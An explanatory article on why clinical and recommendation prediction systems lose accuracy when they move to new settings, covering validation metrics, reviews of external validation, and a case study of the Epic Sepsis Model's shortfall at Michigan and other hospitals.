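# Why prediction and recommendation systems lose accuracy outside the settings where they were validated, and how transfer is tested

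## What does a validation score measure?

A prediction system takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and estimates something not yet observed, such as whether the patient will die within 28 days. A recommendation system ranks items (films, products, sometimes treatments) by how well each is likely to suit a person. Hospitals, shops, banks and public agencies use both. Before they use a system, someone usually measures its accuracy on past cases with known outcomes. The result, called a validation score, describes the system's accuracy in its validation setting, meaning the population, place, period, measurements and outcome definition used in the test. People routinely apply these scores to other settings, and whether that is justified depends on what the score estimates.

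### Two distributions and one score

Write $f$ for the system. It turns inputs $X$ into a prediction $f(X)$, which can later be compared with the true outcome $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $P$, the source distribution, stand for the process that generates cases in the validation setting, inputs and outcomes together. Let $Q$, the target distribution, stand for the same process in the place where someone wants to use the system. In this notation, which follows Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, the expected loss under $P$ is the average loss over an endless supply of cases from $P$:

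$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$R_Q(f)$ is the same average taken over cases from $Q$.

Nobody can observe $R_P(f)$ directly, so developers estimate it with a random hold-out. They set aside a random portion of their cases, build $f$ on the rest, and average the losses on the portion they set aside. Call that average $\hat{R}(f)$. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the conditions under which it is a fair estimate of $R_P(f)$: the held-out cases played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. "Enough" can be made precise. For $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, a bound that Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives from Hoeffding's lemma holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

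$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 held-out cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.012. A developer who measures a 30% error rate can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate under $P$ is no higher than 31.2%.

$Q$ appears nowhere in that bound. The loss at the place of use splits into parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \hat{R}(f) + [R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

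The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The second is the difference between the two settings, which extra cases from $P$ can neither shrink nor reveal. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model that predicts from demographic data whether someone has a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Testing it on ten times as many West Virginians would have given a more precise estimate of its accuracy there, but would not have narrowed the nine-point gap.

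### What the common measures count

Practitioners rarely report a bare expected loss. In medicine they report several measures, and these can disagree about the same system.

The most popular validation score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many medical papers call the c statistic. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A crude summary of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the sum of the predicted risks.

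*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies these measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model was tested on 894 women from a later study than the one used to develop it. It ranked their risks very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low on average. The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, which means there were 23% more cancers than predicted.

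Other measures need a threshold. If surgeons treat any predicted risk of 10% or more as high, the 894 women divide as follows.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the system flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome (414 of 578, or 72%). A surgeon with a flagged patient needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which she does not yet know. If the outcome is rarer in another setting, that alone lowers the PPV but not the sensitivity or specificity.

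AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and this is easy to underrate. Take six invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Risk doubled | Outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | no |
| B | 20% | 40% | no |
| C | 35% | 70% | no |
| D | 40% | 80% | yes |
| E | 45% | 90% | no |
| F | 50% | 100% | yes |

F and D had the outcome and the other four patients did not, which makes eight pairs. F ranks above all four of the others and D ranks above three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The original risks add up to 2.0, and two outcomes occurred. Doubling every risk leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the risks now add up to 4.0, twice the number of outcomes, and F's predicted risk becomes 100%. A clinic that treats at 60% would treat none of the six patients using the original risks, but four using the doubled ones, two of them needlessly. Van Calster and colleagues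 make the same point by lowering the risks. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

### How recommenders work and what their scores count

A recommender learns from a log of past behaviour. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as a link between a user and an item, sometimes with details such as the action, time and context. Ratings and reviews are explicit signs of preference, while clicks, views and purchases are implicit signs, which are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A missing entry does not imply dislike, since the user may never have come across the item. The system uses the log to fit a function that scores every item for every user, then ranks the items a user has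 not yet interacted with and shows the top $k$.

Researchers usually test a recommendation system by hiding part of the log and checking whether the hidden items appear in the system's top $k$. This is offline evaluation, as opposed to an A/B test, which assigns live users at random to different versions of the system. Recall@k is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top $k$, averaged over users. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing them high. A hit at rank $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and the total is divided by the best total possible. Suppose a shopper has four hidden purchases and two of them appear in a list of ten. Recall@10 is 0.5 wherever they appear. NDCG@10 is 0.59 if they are at ranks 1 and 3, and 0.33 if they are at ranks 3 and 7. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) shows that dividing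 by the best possible total can reverse the order of two competing systems.

Both measures use hidden behaviour as a stand-in for what people like. Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, point out that this stand-in is incomplete and biased, because the system in place at the time influenced which items people saw. For a recommender, $P$ therefore includes the effects of the previous system's recommendations.

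### Kinds of validation

Internal validation, such as a random hold-out, tests a system on held-out cases from the same source as the development data. There are other forms. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into parts and test a model on each part after building it from the others. In bootstrapping, they rebuild the model on many resampled copies of the data to estimate how much fitting inflates the model's score.

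The inflation comes from overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its development sample, and it can be large. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and built models from four real predictors of death and ten columns of noise. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. Models built on small samples and scored on those same samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1. Good internal validation corrects for this, and a developer who skips it can't tell from the score how well the model performs even under $P$. But internal validation doesn't show how the model will perform under $Q$. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two portions of a random split "independent", since both come from one dataset.

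Temporal validation tests a system on cases later than all the development data. External validation tests the unchanged system on data from another place, population or organisation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, insist that the model stay unchanged, because refitting it to the new data produces a different model and leaves the original untested. Many medical writers classify temporal validation as a form of external validation. It gives narrower evidence, though, because next year's patients at the same hospital are mostly examined by the same staff with the same scanners.

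The word "external" also doesn't specify how much the new data differ from the old. Riley and colleagues therefore separate reproducibility, which is whether performance holds up in new cases from a similar population and setting, from transportability, which is whether it holds up in a deliberately different population or setting, such as when a model moves from primary care to hospital care. A model could pass validation at five big teaching hospitals similar to the one where it was developed and still be untested for a rural clinic.

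### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is ever permanently validated, although papers tend to call a model validated once it has passed an external test. Their argument has three empirical premises.

Patient populations vary, even between hospitals with the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. AUROCs vary partly because similar patients have similar predicted risks, which makes them harder to rank even if the predictions are as accurate as before. Across 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development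 data to 0.64 in outside data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, recovering about a third of the loss.

Measurements also vary between the people who record them. Wynants and colleagues, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, studied 2,407 patients examined by 40 clinicians. They attributed 20% of the variation in whether patients were recorded as using hormonal therapy to differences between clinicians. Some clinicians recorded almost no users and others recorded about 20%, and they turned out to disagree about what counted. Outcome labels vary too. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they agreed unanimously on 52. More careful measurement at the new site can also make a model worse, because the weights it learned from noisy readings are wrong for precise ones.

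Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end of that period, the model predicted about 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so tracking AUROC alone would not have revealed the growing overestimate of risk.

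If accuracy depends on who the patients are and how staff record them, and both differ from place to place and year to year, then a good result in one setting does not show that a model will be accurate in another. How much accuracy varies depends on the case. A model for deaths from COVID-19, tested in 24 cohorts across 16 countries, had an average AUROC of 0.77, but the range to expect in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. For the observed-to-expected ratio the range was 0.23 to 1.89, so deaths in the next hospital might be a quarter of the predicted number or almost double it. Collins and colleagues describe another COVID-19 model, ISARIC 4C, whose AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 when its developers held out each of nine UK regions in turn. This was an easier test, because those regions share a health service and a period, and the figures cover only how well the model ranks patients by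 risk. Still, some models will vary little between settings, so the variation has to be measured in each case.

Testing a model is useful even though it can't guarantee that the model will work in every setting. A hospital only needs grounds for using the model on its own patients this year, and a test on those patients can supply them. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) names this kind of test and criticizes researchers for too often picking datasets for convenience. This approach can even mean less work. Collins and colleagues accept that an immediate external study may be unnecessary when the development data are large and represent the intended patients, and the internal validation was sound.

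Tests in other settings also provide some evidence. Van Calster and colleagues imagine a model that has done well on recent data in tens of varied locations, with little difference between them. They call this reassuring but say it gives no certainty about the next location or future patients. They reject declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8 in one outside sample. They advise a local study before a hospital adopts a model and suggest monitoring afterwards, with particular attention to calibration, which in practice is usually more fragile than AUROC when a model moves to a new setting.

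## How much accuracy is lost when a system moves?

In reviews of published clinical models, AUROC typically falls by about 0.04 or 0.05 when a model is tested on new patients. Some models lost nothing, and at least one lost 0.39. These figures cover only the minority of models that anyone has tested elsewhere.

### Reviews of clinical models

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, searched for later tests of 127 newly developed risk models. They found an external validation for 32 of them (25%), but an entirely different team had done the work for only 22 (17%). The median change in AUROC was −0.05, and it was similar whether the two teams overlapped (−0.04) or not (−0.05). AUROC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and rose by that much in none, so the losses were not just noise. Some of the decline may not be due to the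 move, though. The starting figure came from the study that developed the model, and it was too high even for the original setting if that study hadn't corrected for overfitting.

A letter to the journal objected that external validation is needed only when a model is worth the effort. The published response called for more rigorous validation.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub et al., 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care patients from routine records. Only 84 (15%) included a test at a geographically separate hospital, although the share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022. In these tests, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). About half the models lost more than 0.05, and about one in twenty gained more than 0.05. The changes ranged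 from a loss of 0.39 to a gain of 0.14.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so an average loss of 0.037 removes about a tenth of the advantage over guessing for a model that scored 0.85. The loss can also be compared with machine learning's lead over the simpler severity scores that hospitals already use. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, the median lead was 0.108 across 17 direct comparisons. The average loss would remove about a third of that lead if the simpler scores lost no accuracy in the same move.

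AUROC can also fail to capture much of the loss. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The competition also scored predictions for usefulness, rewarding warnings given between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. The predictions at the new hospital scored worse on this measure than making no predictions.

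The intensive care average of 0.037 also draws on a narrow set of data. MIMIC, a public dataset from a single American hospital, appears in 67 of the 84 externally validated studies. In 36 of them, the only data came from MIMIC and eICU, another public American dataset. The average is therefore a better estimate of the accuracy lost in moves between a few well-known datasets than in a move to, say, a district hospital in Poland.

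Reviews of other conditions also find that external tests are uncommon. In the sepsis review, 27 of the 75 studies had one, and only three tested a model prospectively. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* puts the share at a third for kidney injury in intensive care. AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower in the new patients, particularly for models from a single centre. Among the diabetes models in *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models*, 22% had an external test, all of them conventional regression models rather than machine-learning models. In *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population*, the share was 36%, but only 19% had a test by independent investigators, and only 58% of the external validations reported calibration.

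### Medical images and camera traps

Systems that classify images also tend to lose a modest amount of accuracy, though a few lose far more. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compares internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Changes ranged from a 44% loss to a 4% gain. Yu, Mohajer and Eng at Johns Hopkins examined 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis. Over 80% did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

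Outside medicine, one of the largest published drops in accuracy comes from wildlife research. Ecologists photograph animals with motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, and classifiers can sort the pictures automatically. Tabak and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to do this on more than 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from the sources it was trained on, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region.

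O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, use this case to argue that a large and varied training set doesn't guarantee transfer. A new camera may photograph animals at other distances and angles, against another background, among species that the system hasn't seen. These differences can combine in too many ways for any finite test set to cover. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading except in highly constrained tasks.

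That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the radiology results, unless hospital scans count as highly constrained. They may, since a scan is far more standardised than a photograph of a forest at night. The 36% is also the lowest result across several datasets, so it is a worst case rather than a typical result. The practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. It is that researchers should publish their test images, state where they expect the accuracy to hold, and give users a tool for running the model on their own labelled pictures.

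### Five antipsychotic trials

Averages over many models can't explain why a particular model lost accuracy. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examines one prediction task in detail, using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One company funded all five trials, which had similar records and used the same symptom scale. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers. Together they had 1,513 patients with usable outcomes.

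Chekroud and colleagues used information collected before treatment to predict whether a patient would be in remission four weeks later. Remission meant that none of eight core symptoms was worse than mild. Their main algorithm was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, sometimes to zero. It received 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, individual symptoms, blood and urine tests, and the assigned treatment. The team tried 400 settings for the shrinkage and kept the one that did best in cross-validation.

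They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 0.5.

| How they tested the model | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build it | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| By cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
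| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

In this study, two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 happened before the model was applied to another trial. The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting, which ordinary internal validation reveals. Moving to another trial lowered accuracy by a further 0.06. That is still serious, because the cross-validated models scored only 0.10 above guessing, and the move removed more than half of that advantage. Pooling four trials didn't help, and neither did using other definitions of a good outcome or switching to random forests, which combine many decision trees and can find complex interactions.

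In an earlier version of the analysis, the models were much less accurate on patients they had not been trained on. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) used 125 predictors and counted a 25% reduction in symptoms as success. The models' balanced accuracies ranged from 75% to 100% on their own training patients, but from 48% to 61% when Chekroud built them on half of a trial and tested them on the other half.

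Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure across trials. The patients may have differed too much, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. Remission rates ran from 24% among the older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial. But the models did little better between the most similar trials, so differences between patients can't fully explain the failure. The trials may also have collected too little data, or the wrong kind, with nothing on social circumstances, for example. Finally, outcomes may depend on how a trial recruits and treats its patients. All the patients in one trial share those conditions, so their effect can't be estimated from that trial's data. If this explanation is right, prediction should be even harder in ordinary clinics, which vary more than company-run trials do.

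In a reply, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor accuracy to the number of predictors. With many uninformative predictors and few patients, an algorithm gives weight to noise, so adding information can make its predictions worse. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including all five from the original study, and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the elastic net scored 0.58 and random forests 0.61. When they added columns of simulated noise to match the original study's number of predictors, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.53, about what Chekroud and colleagues had found across trials.

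Another model combined five algorithms and used only the 33 predictors. It scored 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. It scored 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three further trials that weren't used in training, so this model did better after moving. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those three trials had no placebo group and fewer patients dropped out. A stricter check left out each of the 18 trials in turn. For 16 of them, the model did about as well as on random samples of the same size.

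The reply shows that surplus predictors could have produced the original result, but not that they did, and Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that differences between trials may have played a part. They chose their 33 predictors partly because these had looked promising in earlier analyses, which may inflate the scores. The model may also be relying on the trivial fact that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it. Hieronymus and colleagues describe accuracy of 0.63 to 0.68 as far from clinically useful.

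### Systems that kept their accuracy

In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) found that predictions about antipsychotic treatment transferred between two groups that differed more than most of the five trials did. The first group was 594 people with established schizophrenia, with an average age of 41, of whom 31% were in remission after three months. The second was 323 people in a first episode, with an average age of 26, of whom 68% were in remission. The model built on the first group had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that group and 63.5% in the second. The model built on the second group had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% in that group and 65.7% in the first.

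Accuracy depended heavily on the outcome being predicted. Models of a patient's total symptom score at three months remained reasonably accurate in the opposite group, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.58. But people who start with severe symptoms tend to end with more of them, so part of that accuracy may come from knowing the starting score. Predictions of the percentage change in symptoms, which is closer to what a doctor choosing a drug wants to know, had correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 in their original group and 0.20 and 0.14 in the opposite group. They lost little accuracy because it was already low in the original group.

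Parkinson's disease models that use different kinds of data have varied widely in how much accuracy they lose in new settings. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy went from 96.4% in its development data to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, and a classifier of electrical brain activity that went from 92.5% to 90.2% across datasets. A voice model fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78. A model based on movement and handwriting fell from a balanced accuracy of about 82% to between 38% and 65% when tested on languages left out of its training. Signals tied to language could plausibly transfer poorly, but these are only a few studies, and a model using molecular markers also lost 0.11 in AUROC.

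Even when a model's score is unchanged or higher at a new site, the patients there still need to be compared with the original group. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes one model whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because the two groups progressed to cancer at different rates. Another model's AUROC barely changed (0.849, then 0.861), but its calibration was poor in the new patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues regard a marked rise as a sign that the new cases are different, often in ways that make them easier to rank. They suggest also training a new model on the new hospital's data. Its score is a rough estimate of the best result achievable there, which helps readers judge whether the imported model did well or was just tested on easier cases.

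### What gets published

Published estimates of accuracy loss could be too high or too low. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal score. Part of that algorithm's lead is usually luck, and would disappear on any new data, even from the same hospital. Journals that favour high internal scores would exaggerate losses in the same way. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* reports signs of publication bias in internal results, whose pooled AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.78 after the reviewers removed one small study. Striking failures also attract attention, as happened with Epic's sepsis model, a widely used commercial alert.

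Published studies can also understate losses in other ways. Researchers who validate their own model elsewhere may have designed it to transfer, and Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that untested models could lose more accuracy. Researchers can also leave poor results from other settings out of their papers. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in the intensive care studies, but many reviewers don't check for it. Two of the three meta-analyses of hypertension models in *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* had not assessed it.

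One way around the problem is to take a set of published models and test them all. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, did this with 104 models in 158 independent validations. These are the cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell by 0.12, more than twice the typical loss in the reviews. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to a narrower mix of patients in the validation data. The remaining 0.06 or so is only slightly larger than the usual published loss, and the reviews' averages aren't adjusted for patient mix in the same way. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the literature understates how much accuracy a model loses when it moves.

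## Why did a widely used sepsis predictor fall short of its maker's figures?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to provide that warning. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

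Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. An early study of five hospitals, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), called the model moderately accurate and better than the hospitals' existing warning score. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the development data. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis, the AUROC was 0.63. The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20 lower than Epic had reported, roughly three to five times the typical loss in reviews of clinical models.

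The model fell short of Epic's figures at other hospitals as well as at Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 11 results for version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. Single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The results are not fully independent, since nine come from one hospital network and the other two come from Michigan over overlapping periods.

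### What counted as sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers infer it from records. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used cases billed as sepsis and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead identified sepsis by either public-health surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

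Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. The 0.63 and the 0.76 to 0.83 therefore don't measure quite the same thing. But a hospital wants to find patients who are becoming septic, and a model's accuracy at predicting which patients the hospital will later bill for sepsis is a poor guide to how well the model finds them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in 2022 that Sepsis-3, a consensus definition it has since adopted, did not exist when it developed version 1. The development data do end in 2015, and Sepsis-3 appeared in February 2016, but Epic released the model two years after Sepsis-3.

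Results for version 2, which Epic released in 2022, give an idea of how much the definition of sepsis can affect measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran this version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions. AUPRC, in the last column, is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity.

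| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Federal quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 across sepsis definitions, although the patients and scores were identical. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but ranked patients best under SEP-1. One possible reason is that onset came latest under SEP-1, at a median of 5.8 hours after arrival, which gave the model more data. The definition also affected AUPRC, which was best under Sepsis-3. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that even small changes within one definition can affect performance.

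### Scores that followed the doctors

Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises and triggers an alert for a condition the doctor is already treating. An evaluation that includes scores from after the order will count that alert as a success. This is a form of leakage, in which a model is tested with information it would not have when the prediction was needed.

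Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment, since doctors use these when they suspect sepsis.

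| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did no better than guessing when only scores from before both events were counted.

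Part of that fall occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record for a septic patient dropped from 79 to 22. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on what doctors had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 loss came from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 may reflect its dependence on clinicians' decisions.

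Epic's reported range falls between 0.62 and 0.87, so the choice of which scores to count could alone produce a gap as large as the one at Michigan. This doesn't show which scores Epic counted.

Late alerts were also a problem in two emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 encounters there and found that half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun. The PPV was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours, and 31.4% when sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted.

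Epic responded to the Kamran study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in other workflows had published better patient outcomes, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Such results are compatible with a low AUROC, because a hospital that introduces alerts may also change how its staff look for and respond to sepsis. They are evidence about those whole programmes and don't support the AUROC that Epic had reported.

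### Thresholds and types of hospital

In 2021, Epic had instead objected that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a hospital should tune the model before using it (statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The threshold can't explain an AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

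The objection is stronger against the false-alarm figures, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts. But EHRIntelligence quotes a later study in which higher thresholds left too many cases undetected and made the delays worse.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That figure comes from the Michigan study, where these patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, so staff would have had to review about 38 to find each of these patients.

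Differences between hospitals explain more. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of version 1 at nine hospitals, across more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Patel and colleagues' figures for the nine hospitals mostly fit this pattern. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where 4% to 5% did.

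Since these figures come from one study, different definitions of sepsis are unlikely to explain the spread among the nine hospitals. But even the model's best result at those hospitals was below Epic's lowest figure. Patient mix can't explain the whole shortfall unless sepsis was easier to predict in patients at Epic's three development systems than at all nine hospitals. The definition and timing of sepsis probably explain much of the rest. None of these studies changed one factor at a time on Epic's own data, so we can't tell from them exactly how much each factor contributed.

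### Version 2 at four health systems

For version 2, Epic replaced the formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also adopted Sepsis-3 and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. The model still uses medication records.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and outside results have been similar. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained the model locally. For each system, they chose the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

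| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median warning before onset, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

A score of 30 evidently doesn't mean the same thing at Michigan as at Emory. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it would need a local test to find that out. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At every site, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

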